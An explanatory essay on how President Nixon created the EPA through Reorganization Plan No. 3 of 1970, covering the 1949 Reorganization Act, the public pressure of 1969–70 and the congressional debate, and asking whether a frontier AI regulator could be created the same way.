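# How Nixon Created the Environmental Protection Agency by Reorganization Plan, and Whether a Frontier AI Regulator Could Be Created the Same Way

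## How federal agencies get their powers, and what happened in 1970

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets and enforces U.S. federal limits on pollution. President Richard Nixon created it in 1970 without asking Congress to pass a law founding it. He sent Congress a reorganization plan, a document in which a President proposes to move, merge or abolish agencies and their duties. Under a statute then in force, such a plan took effect unless the House or the Senate voted it down, and neither did. The plan put a single administrator in charge of pollution programs that Congress had already enacted and that several departments were running. The statute has since expired, but some people who want the federal government to regulate the most advanced AI systems still wonder whether an agency for that purpose could be created the same way. The answer depends a good deal on what a federal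 agency needs before it can act.

### Functions, money and offices

An agency needs functions, money and offices, and it depends on Congress for all of them.

A function is a power or duty that a law gives to a named officer or agency. In 1970, for example, registering pesticides was a function of the Secretary of Agriculture under the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act. The Secretary of the Interior could not register a pesticide or refuse to, even if Interior's scientists knew how it affected fish. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Organizing Executive Branch Agencies* (2025), a law that authorizes one officer to act does not authorize any other officer to take the same action. The Supreme Court stated the general rule in 2022, when it blocked a federal rule on Covid-19 vaccination and testing at large employers. It said that agencies are "creatures of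 statute" and have only the authority that Congress has provided.

An agency gets its money through an appropriation, a law in which Congress allows it to spend public funds for stated purposes. The Constitution forbids agencies to draw on the Treasury in any other way, and the Antideficiency Act bars officials from spending more than Congress has appropriated. Appropriations often name a recipient too. The Congressional Research Service notes that if Congress gives funds to one body for a particular task, the executive branch generally cannot give them to a different body for that task without further legislation. Two departments that agreed to combine their programs might therefore need new legislation to combine the budgets.

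An office is a position that exists in law, so a President can appoint someone to it and Congress can give that person functions. The Supreme Court has called Congress's control over offices "plenary". Congress decides whether they exist, what their holders do and what they pay. In practice, Congress leaves department heads some room to set up and rearrange smaller units inside their own departments. A new agency outside every department, with a Senate-confirmed head, needs a stronger legal basis than this discretion.

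Nixon's plan, reproduced in the EPA's *Reorganization Plan No. 3 of 1970* (1970), dealt with each of these needs in turn. Section 1 established the agency, with an Administrator, a Deputy Administrator and up to five Assistant Administrators appointed by the President with the Senate's consent. Section 2 transferred to the Administrator a list of functions "vested by law" in other officers. Section 4 provided for the transfer of the staff, property, records and unspent appropriations that went with those functions. The plan created only the agency and its offices, and it could transfer the functions and money because Congress had already approved them.

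### Departments, independent agencies and commissions

Executive departments, such as Agriculture and the Interior, are the large divisions of the federal government whose heads sit in the President's Cabinet. An independent agency is outside these departments. An independent regulatory commission is a regulator with several members that Congress set up to operate with less presidential control. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), for instance, has five commissioners who serve seven-year terms. The Congressional Research Service's *Administrative Law Primer* says that "independent" has no strict definition, and writers often use the word for agencies that the President cannot fully control.

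The EPA is an independent agency only in the sense that it belongs to no department. One Administrator runs it, and the President can dismiss that person at will. Nixon told Congress that pollution called for "a strong, independent agency." He argued that each department's own mission influenced its view of the environment, and that any department that set the standards would constantly be making decisions that bound the others.

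In 2026 the difference between an agency like the EPA and a commission like the FTC became much smaller. For about ninety years, the law had let a President remove an FTC commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." On 29 June, the Supreme Court struck down that protection 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), reasoning that the President must be able to remove officers who exercise executive power. According to the ruling's official summary, if Congress could shield FTC commissioners, it could also take the EPA out of the President's control. The majority plainly regarded that as a reason to reject the argument for the protection.

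The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the President can now probably remove members of dozens of other commissions without cause. Federal Reserve governors are an exception, because the Court upheld their protection the same day it decided *Slaughter*. Congress can still slow a commission down, for example by requiring a quorum or a supermajority vote before it acts. But anyone designing a new regulator in late 2026 gives up less by choosing a single head, as at the EPA, than they would have a year earlier.

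### Pollution control before the EPA

Before 1970, Congress legislated on pollution one subject at a time and gave each subject to whichever department seemed closest to it. The Department of Agriculture registered pesticides under a 1947 law. The federal water program, which dated from 1948, moved from the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) to the Department of the Interior in 1966. HEW kept the air program, which began in 1955, and ran a solid waste program under a 1965 law. The Atomic Energy Commission set radiation standards, following broad guidelines from the Federal Radiation Council, a body of agency representatives. The laws differed in how officials could enforce them, and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026) finds no formal process or structure for coordinating the agencies. *The Birth of EPA* (Lewis, 1985), published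 in the EPA's own magazine, notes that the air program gained enforcement powers in 1963 and the authority to set standards for new cars in 1965, but made little effective use of either during the 1960s.

Uranium mining was an early example of where this could lead. In 1967 the public learned that almost a hundred uranium miners had died of lung cancer since the 1940s. *The Job Safety Law of 1970*, by the Labor Department's historian, MacLaury, recounts that several federal agencies had limited jurisdiction over the mines, but none had clear responsibility and there was very little enforcement. On 4 May the Federal Radiation Council met to recommend a limit on the miners' exposure, but deadlocked between the Atomic Energy Commission's figure and a stricter one from the Labor Department. The next day the Secretary of Labor, Willard Wirtz, adopted the stricter standard on his own, under a 1936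 law on working conditions in government contract work. The council could only advise, but Wirtz could act because he already had a legal function to use, even though he had previously been reluctant to treat uranium mining as his department's business.

By the spring of 1970 Nixon had a proposal for ending this dispersal. It came from the President's Advisory Council on Executive Organization, a panel led by the businessman Roy Ash that most accounts call the Ash Council. The *Ash Council Memo* (1970) pointed out that the divisions between programs did not match the way pollution behaves. A plant that cleans its smoke may be left with solid waste, which then pollutes land or water and becomes another office's problem. The memo recommended merging the main programs into one agency outside the departments. It said the transfers could be made "by legislation or reorganization plan," and Nixon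 chose a reorganization plan.

### The main dates

- **1 January 1970:** Nixon signs the National Environmental Policy Act, which creates the Council on Environmental Quality to advise the President.
- **29 April 1970:** The Ash Council sends Nixon its memo. (Lewis puts the report at 15 April, but the memo itself bears the later date.)
- **9 July 1970:** Nixon sends Reorganization Plan No. 3 to Congress.
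- **28 September 1970:** The House rejects a resolution that would have blocked the plan.
- **2 December 1970:** The plan takes effect, 146 days after Nixon submitted it, and the EPA opens.
- **29 December 1970:** Nixon signs the Occupational Safety and Health Act.
- **1984:** Congress ratifies the reorganization plans then in effect, including the one behind the EPA.
- **31 December 1984:** The President's authority to submit new plans expires.

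### Founding an agency by statute

The EPA has never had an organic statute. *What is administrative law*, from the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, describes this as the law in which Congress lays out an agency's purpose and structure, which the agency must then carry out. Such a law usually sets out the agency's general powers as well. The EPA instead administers more than a dozen pollution laws, each with its own powers and limits, and the Congressional Research Service finds no single "origin statute" behind the agency. The EPA even adopted its own mission, "to protect human health and the environment," to meet a general requirement that agencies have missions and strategic plans.

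The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates safety at work, is a useful comparison because its law dates from the month the EPA opened. The *OSH Act of 1970* (1970) begins by stating its purpose, which is to assure safe and healthful conditions, so far as possible, for every working man and woman in the country. It then requires employers to keep their workplaces free of recognized hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. It empowers the Secretary of Labor to set binding standards after publishing a proposal, allowing thirty days for comment and holding a hearing if an objector requests one. If workers face grave danger, the Secretary can issue an emergency standard that applies at once. The Act also creates a commission to decide disputed cases and an institute to do research, and it authorizes appropriations for the work. Nixon's plan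 has no comparable provisions and places no duties on factories or cities.

OSHA has described itself as one of three agencies that the Act established, but the Act gives the main powers to the Secretary of Labor. *The Occupational Safety and Health Administration* (MacLaury, 1984) records that the Secretary, James Hodgson, set up OSHA inside the department to administer the law, effective 28 April 1971. The EPA as an organization therefore arguably has the firmer legal basis, since its founding document names it and its Administrator. OSHA's advantage is in its functions, because Congress wrote them together for one purpose and attached them to a duty that covers most private employers.

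That law took nearly three years to pass. President Lyndon Johnson asked for a job safety program in January 1968. Unions supported the bill, but the US Chamber of Commerce fought the powers it would have given the Secretary of Labor, and it never came to a vote. Nixon offered his own version in August 1969 and signed the final Act at the end of 1970. The reorganization plan took only 146 days, but that count leaves out the years from 1947 to 1969, when Congress passed the laws whose functions the plan moved. The arguments over whether Washington should have those powers at all had mostly taken place by the time Nixon sent the plan.

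### Why the precedent appeals to people who want an AI regulator

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A frontier AI regulator would be a federal body that could set and enforce binding rules for the companies that develop these models. For example, it might require safety tests before a release, inspect a developer's security, or fine a company that broke the rules. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, tests AI models, but expertise in testing does not give it the power to forbid a release.

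The most obvious attractions of the 1970 method are its speed and the rule that a plan took effect unless the House or the Senate voted against it. An ordinary bill has to pass both chambers.

The Ash Council's case for a separate agency also applies fairly well to AI. The council wanted standards set outside any department whose interests they might affect, and the first EPA Administrator, William Ruckelshaus, stressed that the agency had "no obligation to promote agriculture or commerce." People who worry about an AI safety office inside the Commerce Department, which exists partly to promote American business, make much the same argument.

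Officials told Congress in 1970 that the plan was a beginning and that the EPA's functions would probably grow. Those functions did grow, as Congress passed new pollution laws and strengthened old ones. An advocate of AI regulation can hope for the same sequence, in which a President first gathers the existing offices into one agency and Congress later gives it stronger powers.

Nixon could draw on two decades of pollution law that already covered pesticide makers, car makers and polluters of rivers. A President who wanted to create an AI regulator the same way would first need Congress to revive the expired reorganization authority, and could then transfer only the powers over AI developers that existing laws already provide.

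## Public pressure before the plan: the oil spill, the river fire and the election

Popular histories often trace the EPA to two disasters of 1969, an oil spill off Santa Barbara, California, and a fire on the Cuyahoga River in Cleveland, Ohio, and federal agencies have done so too. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's *45 Years after the Santa Barbara Oil Spill* lists the EPA among the spill's legacies. *Fables of the Cuyahoga* (Adler 2002) quotes an EPA publication that counts the fire among the "seminal events" behind the agency's creation.

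The story contains three claims: that the disasters made Americans more worried about pollution, that this worry made Nixon act, and that it made Congress accept what he proposed. The evidence is weaker for each successive claim, and it is much stronger for the spill than for the fire.

### The Santa Barbara blowout

On the morning of 28 January 1969, eight days after Nixon took office, a Union Oil crew was pulling pipe from a 3,500-foot well about five miles offshore. As the pipe came out, the crew had to pump in heavy drilling mud to hold back the oil and gas. *The Santa Barbara Oil Spill* (Clarke and Hemphill, 2002) explains that they pumped too little, and that an emergency attempt to cap the well only raised the pressure inside it. Gas then split the casing that reinforced the well and opened cracks in the seafloor. The U.S. Geological Survey, part of the Interior Department, had given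 Union Oil a waiver to use a shorter casing than federal standards required.

Workers sealed the well on 7 February, but oil kept seeping through the seafloor for most of the year, which is one reason estimates of the volume differ. Clarke and Hemphill estimate about three million gallons over the first eleven days. NOAA's incident record, *Santa Barbara Well blowout; Santa Barbara, California*, gives 100,000 barrels, or 4.2 million gallons, by December. Alan Allen, a scientist who disputed Union Oil's figures, calculated 3.3 million gallons, which is the more reliable estimate according to Pacific Standard's *What Can the 1969 Santa Barbara Oil Spill Teach Us*.

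Accounts of the harm also differ. Oil up to six inches thick coated 35 miles of coast. Rescuers counted 3,600 dead seabirds, while Pacific Standard puts the total number of birds killed at 9,000. Clarke and Hemphill call the ecological impact catastrophic, but NOAA judges the environmental effects "relatively minimal". It considers the economic losses extensive, partly because commercial fishing in the area stopped until April.

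The three national television networks put 50 reporters on the oil spill, according to the Environmental Law Institute's *Oil Spill Kicked Off Anti-Pollution Era* (2019). Union Oil's president, Fred Hartley, said he was amazed "at the publicity for the loss of a few birds." Nixon halted drilling in federal waters off California the day after the slick reached land. He flew over the spill on 21 March and told residents on the beach that it had "touched the conscience of the American people."

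Industrial cities had lived with filthy water for decades without attracting nearly as much attention. Spezio (2018), in *The Santa Barbara Oil Spill of 1969*, points out that Santa Barbara's residents were largely rich, white and Republican. Families who had moved away from factories to escape pollution now saw that it could reach them anyway. The spill was also plainly a federal problem. The well stood on federally controlled seabed, and federal regulators had told California to stay out of drilling decisions there, so nobody in Washington could blame a governor or a mayor for the chaotic response.

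Congress moved quickly. Senator Edmund Muskie of Maine, who chaired the Subcommittee on Air and Water Pollution, changed the agenda of a scheduled hearing so that the subcommittee could question Hartley and hear from local officials. Senator Henry Jackson of Washington reintroduced the bill that became the National Environmental Policy Act. He had worked on it for at least five years, but the House had shown little interest. In 1969 the Senate passed the bill unanimously, and the House passed it by 372 votes to 15.

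Spezio argues from this sequence that the spill accelerated federal environmental law and influenced the creation of the EPA. Peter Alagona, a historian at the University of California, Santa Barbara, similarly told the public radio station WYSU (2019) that the spill turned an already growing issue into legislation. Neither account rules out that earlier work also mattered. Jackson could use the public's anger because he had a bill ready, and an AI accident would probably help legislators most if they had one ready too.

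After the oil spill angered Santa Barbara residents, a local group called Get Oil Out! collected 100,000 signatures for a ban on offshore drilling, but Congress never passed one. Legislators instead used the spill to advance national measures they already favored.

### The Cuyahoga fire and its later fame

Just before noon on Sunday, 22 June 1969, oil and debris on the Cuyahoga River in Cleveland caught fire beneath two railroad trestles. Firefighters had it under control within half an hour, and it caused about $50,000 in damage. Photographers arrived too late to see any flames. Of the city's two daily papers, the *Plain Dealer* ran a picture of the aftermath on its front page and a five-paragraph story on page 11-C, and the *Cleveland Press* ran a photograph with a caption. *Where the River Burned*, by Stradling and Stradling, quotes Betty Klaric, who covered pollution for the *Press*,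 recalling in 2008 that "to us it was just another fire."

Klaric had good reason to think so. The river had burned at least nine times before, as Stradling and Stradling (2008), in *Perceptions of the Burning River*, found in old newspapers. Several of the earlier fires were far worse:

| Year | What the fire did |
|---|---|
| 1912 | Killed five men and destroyed five tugs, a yacht and three dry docks |
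| 1936 | Burned away the wooden piers of a railroad bridge |
| 1948 | Caused about $100,000 in damage, buckled part of a road bridge and cut power to a neighborhood |
| 1952 | Caused between $500,000 and $1.5 million in damage and destroyed three tugs and a shipyard's dry docks |
| 1969 | Caused about $50,000 in damage to two railroad trestles |

The national press took little notice of the fire in June 1969. Stradling and Stradling found no report of it in the *Chicago Tribune* or in the *New York Times* archive, although Adler located a *Times* story that ran only in some editions. On 1 August, *Time* magazine published a short essay on polluted city rivers. It described the Cuyahoga as a river that "oozes rather than flows" and reported that the fire had nearly destroyed two bridges. A photograph below that passage showed a boat surrounded by flames. The picture was from the 1952 fire,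 but the caption gave no date. Stradling and Stradling could not determine whether the editors used the older picture by mistake or on purpose.

Even in Cleveland, the fire did not immediately become a rallying point. In the months afterward, hundreds of people, most of them schoolchildren, wrote to Mayor Carl Stokes to complain about dirty air and about Lake Erie, where pollution had closed beaches and killed fish. Few mentioned the river. Another large batch of letters arrived around the first Earth Day, in April 1970, and almost none mentioned the fire.

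The city had also begun to deal with its water pollution before the fire. In November 1968 its voters approved a $100 million bond issue for sewers and river cleanup by two to one. Adler uses this to question whether the river needed federal regulation, and describes the 1969 blaze as "a little fire" on a river that had already begun to recover. Stradling and Stradling agree that the river had improved since the 1950s, but reply that the new sewage works were barely under way and would not have stopped factories from discharging waste directly into the water. The historians largely agree about the fire itself.

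Most of the fire's fame came too late to influence Nixon's plan, which he sent to Congress in July 1970. *National Geographic* featured the river that December, the month the EPA opened. A study group organized by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader began its 1971 book on water pollution with the fire, and Randy Newman's song about it came out in 1972. Before the plan, *Audubon* magazine had put the "burning river" on its back cover in November 1969, and Stokes had told Muskie's subcommittee in April 1970 that the Cuyahoga had become a symbol of polluted rivers. So people in Washington had heard of the fire, but this is weak evidence that it led to the EPA.

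Stradling and Stradling attribute the 1969 fire's later fame partly to the decline of industry. Clevelanders had once worried about river fires because they threatened docks, bridges and jobs. The city lost 60,000 manufacturing jobs in roughly the two decades after 1952, and people who no longer depended on the riverside factories found it easier to see a burning river as an environmental disaster. The 1969 fire was also the Cuyahoga's last, so it fitted a story in which federal law solved the problem. That story remains popular. The University of Cincinnati's *The burning river that fueled a US green movement* (2025) promotes a BBC article that presents the river as the movement's origin and quotes David Stradling as an expert.

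### Concern before and after 1969

Americans were worrying about pollution well before the oil spill and the river fire. Lewis attributes this concern mostly to decades of visible pollution and to Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, a 1962 bestseller about the dangers of pesticides, and does not mention the Santa Barbara spill. In 1965 David Blaushild, a car dealer from the Cleveland suburbs, brought more than 200,000 letters and petition signatures to a federal conference on Lake Erie. He wanted officials to enforce existing pollution laws.

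Opinion polls weakly support the same conclusion. Adler, citing the historian Terence Kehoe, reports that polls from the late 1960s showed a "dramatic upswing" in concern about the environment, especially water. He gives neither percentages nor the wording of the questions, so readers can't tell whether the rise began before or after the January 1969 spill. He also notes that subscriptions to environmental publications grew sharply between 1968 and 1970, but that growth too may have started before the spill.

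The change felt abrupt to some people in government. In August 1969 Senator Ted Stevens of Alaska complained that thousands of people talking about ecology had come "suddenly out of the woodwork." Chuck Elkins, a budget examiner who handled most of the federal pollution programs at the time, was still puzzled in a 2013 interview for the EPA Alumni Association's *Behind the Scenes at the Creation of EPA*. He said he had thought of his work as a minor specialty, and then "all of a sudden everybody is talking about the environment."

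The largest display of this concern was the first Earth Day, on 22 April 1970, a day of demonstrations and "teach-ins," or informal public classes. Senator Gaylord Nelson of Wisconsin proposed it, and Spezio credits him with using the outrage over the Santa Barbara oil spill to launch it. Lewis and Elkins both put the turnout at 20 million, which Elkins notes was one in ten Americans. Neither explains who counted or how, and people at separate events across the country would have been hard to count, so the figure is best read as a rough sign that turnout was enormous.

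Nixon had commissioned the Ash Council's study and sent Congress a long list of proposals before Earth Day, so Earth Day was not why he began working on the environment. It could still have affected what he did next. The council's memo arrived a week later, and Lewis thinks Earth Day's success gave its recommendations more force.

There is good evidence that the Santa Barbara spill increased public concern, which was already growing. There is very little evidence that the Cuyahoga fire had any national effect before the summer of 1970.

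### Nixon, Muskie and the message of February 1970

The Nixon Foundation, which promotes Nixon's legacy, acknowledges that he gave the environment comparatively little time in his 1968 campaign. In the first half of 1969 he set up a council of Cabinet members and a citizens' advisory committee on environmental quality, but critics called them ceremonial bodies with almost no power. According to Lewis, the criticism stung Nixon, and in December he appointed a White House committee to consider whether the country needed a separate environmental agency.

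Nixon's most dangerous critic was Senator Edmund Muskie, who had for years been the leading advocate of water pollution control in Congress. Muskie had made dozens of speeches on ecology, and by early 1970 he was the front-runner for the 1972 Democratic presidential nomination. The Nixon Foundation says it was also evident that the environment would be a major issue in the congressional elections of November 1970. It describes Nixon's decision to create the EPA as partly political and partly a matter of conviction. Because the Foundation has an interest in presenting him as high-minded, it had little reason to invent the political motive.

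On 10 February 1970 Nixon tried to take the lead with his *Special Message to the Congress on Environmental Quality* (Nixon, 1970). It announced 37 measures, 23 that needed legislation and 14 that he could take himself. He asked for national air quality standards, federal control over all navigable waters, fines of up to $10,000 a day for polluters who missed the standards, and $4 billion over four years toward new sewage treatment plants. He wrote that pollution came mostly "from choices neglected" and that fighting it was "not a search for villains." He did not mention the Santa Barbara spill or the Cuyahoga fire.

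In his February message to Congress, Nixon was still planning to strengthen the existing departments and did not propose a new agency. He said that federal environmental programs had grown up piecemeal and that their missions sometimes conflicted. Once the Ash Council had reported, he would recommend a "major reassignment of responsibilities among Departments." Meanwhile, he asked Congress to let the Secretary of the Interior subpoena polluters and seek emergency court orders against them, and to let the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare regulate what went into gasoline.

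Elkins, who served on the committee that drafted the message, later recalled that Congress had just passed the National Environmental Policy Act and that Nixon was "not to be outdone." The White House asked the agencies what they wanted changed, the budget office reviewed their answers, and the committee turned the most acceptable ideas into a draft. Its members first heard about a possible new agency during this work. Another member, John Quarles, was then at the Interior Department and later became a deputy administrator of the EPA. According to the Environmental Law Institute's summary of his memoir, Nixon responded to Santa Barbara by starting an anti-pollution campaign that he expected to be popular.

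These accounts are recollections, and some details are wrong. Elkins puts the Cuyahoga fire in 1968, and the Nixon Foundation calls Muskie a senator from Massachusetts. But they agree on the main point, and the order of events fits it. Nixon showed little interest during the campaign, took modest steps after the spill, and did much more once Muskie and Jackson had put him on the defensive.

It is therefore reasonable to say that public concern made Nixon act on pollution, but it is harder to establish that it made him choose a separate agency. He had asked the Ash Council to look at how the whole government was organized, so he might have reorganized some environmental programs anyway. His adviser John Ehrlichman, who led a White House review of environmental policy, came to favor combining the programs because they were badly coordinated and their overlaps were expensive. According to the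 Foundation, Ehrlichman also cared about nature. Concern about pollution made a reorganization urgent and politically attractive, but the case for the one Nixon chose came from people who studied administration.

### What moved Congress

The claim that public concern made Congress consent is the hardest to test, because Congress could consent by doing nothing, and members who did nothing left no record of their reasons.

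The limited evidence comes from events surrounding the plan. The votes on the National Environmental Policy Act suggest that by late 1969 very few members of Congress wanted to be seen opposing environmental protection. The Nixon Foundation says that legislators of both parties, activists and the general public welcomed the plan. Muskie was gracious in the end, telling William Ruckelshaus, "I hope that you become known as Mr. Clean," when the Senate considered him as the first EPA Administrator on 1 December 1970.

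Public concern may not be why members of Congress accepted the plan, which was fairly easy to accept anyway. It put no new duties on industry, and even a member who didn't care about pollution could think that one agency would run the programs better than several. Public concern probably mattered most by discouraging anyone from organizing serious opposition. That was enough for Nixon because the plan would take effect if Congress did nothing.

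## What a reorganization plan was and how Congress let this one take effect

A reorganization plan that neither chamber rejected in time had the force of a statute. Plan No. 3 of 1970, for example, transferred the Secretary of Agriculture's pesticide functions to the EPA's Administrator. From the day the plan took effect, officials had to read the 1947 pesticide law as if it named the Administrator instead of the Secretary.

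A reorganization plan could do more than an executive order but less than an ordinary bill. An executive order is the President's instruction to officials, and unless a statute allows more, it can't take a function that Congress gave to one officer and give it to another. Department heads can often rearrange their own bureaus, as James Hodgson did when he set up OSHA, but only with functions their department already has. A bill can create powers as well as move them, but both chambers have to pass it, and members can rewrite it or never let it out of committee. A plan could move functions between departments and take effect without a vote in either chamber.

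### From Hoover to the 1949 Act

The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Reorganization Authority* (2025) traces this authority to Herbert Hoover, who argued for it as Secretary of Commerce in the 1920s and obtained it as President in 1932. It let the President reorganize agencies by executive order, but either chamber of Congress could cancel an order within 60 days. In 1933, just before Franklin Roosevelt took office, Congress dropped that special power to cancel but kept a waiting period. Roosevelt's Executive Order 6166, issued that June and reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees*, put national cemeteries under the National Park Service and moved the United States Shipping Board's functions into the Commerce Department. He could make these changes by executive order only because a statute allowed it.

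Under the 1939 and 1945 reorganization acts, a plan submitted by the President took effect unless both chambers of Congress voted against it. The *Reorganization Act of 1949* let either chamber block a plan alone. Blocking a plan arguably never became easier than this while plans still took effect by default.

By 1970 the device was routine. Presidents submitted more than 100 plans between 1932 and 1980, and most took effect. Harry Truman sent 41 in his second term, 36 of them based on the work of a commission that Hoover led. Many plans made only small changes, but some built large organizations:

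- the Federal Security Agency, which combined human service offices, in 1939
- the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare in 1953
- the Office of Management and Budget, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and the EPA in 1970
- the Federal Emergency Management Agency in 1978

### What a plan could contain in July 1970

Nixon used the 1949 Act, which by then formed chapter 9 of title 5 of the U.S. Code. The president's authority to submit plans under it had expired at the end of 1968, and Congress revived it in March 1969. According to the amendment notes in *5 U.S.C. · Chapter 9*, a plan then had to reach Congress before 1 April 1971. Nixon sent Plan No. 3 less than nine months before that deadline.

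A plan could transfer or consolidate agencies and functions, let an officer delegate functions, and abolish an agency that had no functions left. It could also create posts for the people who would run a reorganized agency. The head could be one person or a board, and any fixed term could last no more than four years. The President had to declare that each change served at least one of six purposes, such as increasing efficiency or grouping agencies by their main purpose. He was also supposed to estimate the savings and itemize them as far as practicable, but Nixon told Congress that itemizing them was not practical.

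The 1949 Act also barred a plan from abolishing an executive department or merging it with another. A plan could not extend an agency or function beyond the end date set by law, or lengthen an officer's legal term.

The limit that mattered most for the EPA was that a plan could not authorize an agency to exercise a function "not expressly authorized by law" when the President sent the plan to Congress, so every power a new agency received had to belong to some officer already. Congress had put a shorter version of this rule into the 1939 Act.

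When the House debated Plan No. 3, Durward Hall of Missouri asked whether the EPA would control the Defense Department's work on pollution at its bases. According to the Congressional Record (1970), the official transcript, John Erlenborn of Illinois said no, because a plan could transfer only functions that already existed. Chet Holifield of California, who managed the debate, compared the President's power to "moving checkers over on a checker board."

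Holifield also told the House that a President could not abolish functions by plan, but the 1949 Act expressly allowed it. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress granted this power in 1933, left it out of the 1939 Act and restored it in 1945. Congress did not protect enforcement functions and statutory programs from abolition by plan until 1977.

Other limits in the current text are also newer than the EPA. The rule that a plan must keep to one subject dates from 1971. The U.S. Code now bars a plan from creating an agency outside the existing departments and independent agencies. The 1949 Act had no such limit. If it had, Nixon could not have created the EPA by plan.

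The rules for creating cabinet departments had tightened before 1970. Truman had proposed new departments by plan, and a plan created one in 1953, but Holifield told the House that a new department now required a regular statute. A Department of the Environment would therefore have required a bill in 1970.

### Why silence meant consent

The 1949 Act set out the procedure in detail:

1. The President delivered the plan to both chambers on the same day, while both were in session.
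2. A count of 60 calendar days began. It paused whenever either chamber adjourned for more than three days, and it started again from zero if Congress adjourned for good at the end of a session.
3. A member who objected could introduce a resolution of disapproval. The Act fixed its wording, which said only that the chamber "does not favor" the plan, and each resolution could cover only one plan.
4. If a committee held the resolution for ten days without reporting it, a member who supported the resolution could ask the full chamber to take it back.
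5. The chamber could debate the resolution for up to ten hours, and nobody could amend it.
6. If either chamber passed such a resolution within the 60 days, the plan failed. Otherwise it took effect.

This power to block executive action without passing a law is called a legislative veto. The Supreme Court held it unconstitutional in 1983.

The procedure put the burden on a plan's opponents, because a plan took effect if Congress did nothing, while an ordinary bill would fail. In return, a committee chairman who favored the plan could not block the opponents' resolution of disapproval, and a limit on debate kept senators from filibustering it.

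These rights had some practical value. Nixon's *Reorganization Plan No. 2 of 1970* (1970) turned the Bureau of the Budget into the Office of Management and Budget and set up a Domestic Council in the White House. Voteview's record of House vote 240 (1970) shows that on 13 May, two months before Nixon sent Plan No. 3, the House rejected a resolution against Plan No. 2 by only 193 votes to 164. Members were willing to oppose a reorganization they disliked, so inattention alone does not explain why Plan No. 3 took effect.

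The ban on amendments favored the President even when members were paying attention. Howard Robison of New York told the House he might have preferred to put pollution control under the Secretary of the Interior. But he said members could only approve or disapprove the plan, and he supported it.

### Plan No. 3, section by section

The text reproduced by the EPA has seven sections, nearly all of which follow directly from something in the 1949 Act.

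| Section | What it did | Basis in the 1949 Act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Established the EPA and the offices of its leaders | A plan could provide for the officers of an agency that a reorganization produced |
| 2 | Transferred functions to the Administrator, and several advisory and hearing boards to the EPA | A plan could transfer functions and parts of agencies |
| 3 | Let the Administrator assign those functions to others in the EPA | A plan could authorize an officer to delegate |
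| 4 | Let the budget director decide which staff, property, records and unspent money would move | A plan had to provide for all of these |
| 5 | Let the President fill the new posts temporarily with people already in the executive branch | No exact counterpart; the nearest is the power to provide for officers |
| 6 | Abolished the Federal Water Quality Administration and the Federal Radiation Council | A plan could abolish an agency with no functions left |
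| 7 | Delayed the plan by 60 days | A plan could set a later starting date than the Act's own |

Section 2, by far the longest, identifies most functions by the law that created them or the bureau that carried them out, without describing them. A reader had to consult the pesticide law to learn what the Administrator could do about a pesticide. The list ends with a clause that also transferred any function "incidental to or necessary for" the main ones, including existing authority to write regulations. Without that clause, the Administrator might have received a program but lacked some minor power needed to run it.

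The plan gave nearly all the functions, including pesticide registration, to the Administrator personally, which was more work than one person could realistically do. Section 3 therefore let the Administrator redelegate functions, or hand them to other officers, but only within the EPA.

Under the 1949 Act, money that moved with a program could pay only for the purposes Congress had originally approved, so the new Administrator could not use unspent sewage grants to study smog.

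Section 6 abolished the two bodies "exclusive of any functions," because section 2 had already moved their duties. Existing regulations, permits and orders stayed in force under the 1949 Act, and a lawsuit against the old agency could continue against the new one after the change in December 1970.

### The hearings and the objections

House and Senate subcommittees held hearings in the summer of 1970. *An Agency For The Environment*, part of the EPA's history, names Holifield as chairman of the House subcommittee, but the Congressional Record shows that John Blatnik of Minnesota chaired it and that Holifield was acting chairman of the full Committee on Government Operations. The difference matters because Blatnik became one of the plan's critics.

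Blatnik's subcommittee met on 22 and 23 July and 4 August. Abraham Ribicoff of Connecticut chaired the Senate hearings on 28 and 29 July. The main witnesses for the plan were Russell Train, who chaired the Council on Environmental Quality, and Roy Ash. Officials from Agriculture, the Interior and HEW also supported it, though all three departments stood to lose programs. Their support is weak evidence of their own views, since they worked for the President who had proposed the plan. Several farm organizations wanted pesticide registration to stay at Agriculture.

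John Dingell of Michigan, a Democrat and a committed conservationist, was the plan's most forceful opponent. He thought it was too small. It left out the water and sewer grants at Agriculture and at Housing and Urban Development, along with all the pollution work of the Defense and Transportation departments. He also told the House that after the move, new officials would spend a year or two choosing offices and reviewing policies while "practically nothing" happened to protect the environment. He said the same delays had followed the water program's move in 1966.

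He called the plan a "placebo" that would look like action and so delay a real attack on pollution. He wanted a Cabinet department instead, and with Blatnik, John Moss and Henry Reuss he sponsored H.R. 19195, a bill to create a Department of Environmental Quality.

Dingell and Blatnik also objected to the procedure. Dingell complained that a plan came on a "take-it-or-leave-it basis", whereas a bill would let conservationists, the public and even polluters suggest changes. Blatnik said that nobody had consulted the House members who had spent years developing the pollution programs, and that a task this large "should be undertaken by legislation."

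Their bill was more like Nixon's plan than this argument suggests. Most of it would also have transferred existing functions, including nearly everything on Nixon's list, plus the water and sewer grants, the Transportation Department's noise office and the Geological Survey's water division. For 180 days, the President could have moved further related functions into the department by himself. But the bill declared a national policy on the environment, which a plan did not do, and Congress could have added new powers to it before passing it. So Dingell was right that legislation could accomplish more, but he could not show that this Congress would pass it soon.

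Erlenborn agreed that a plan could logically include the Forest Service and the civil works of the Army Corps of Engineers, but asked how far such a proposal would get. In his view, Nixon's plan was "the maximum that can be accomplished now." John Anderson of Illinois added that a larger department might become as hard to manage as HEW.

H. R. Gross of Iowa worried about cost and suspected "empire building." Holifield answered that the plan added only seven positions to about 5,600 existing ones. He said the seven would cost $357,000 a year, although the salaries he had just listed add up to $272,500.

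Other members wanted to know whether their committees would lose control of the programs. Don Clausen of California asked about the committee that handled water pollution bills, and Julia Butler Hansen of Washington had telephoned Holifield about her subcommittee's control over fisheries money. Holifield told both that nothing would change, because the plan moved functions and left the statutes with the committees that had written them. This probably made the plan easier to accept, since members would keep their influence over a program's laws and budget even after it moved.

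### The vote that left no count

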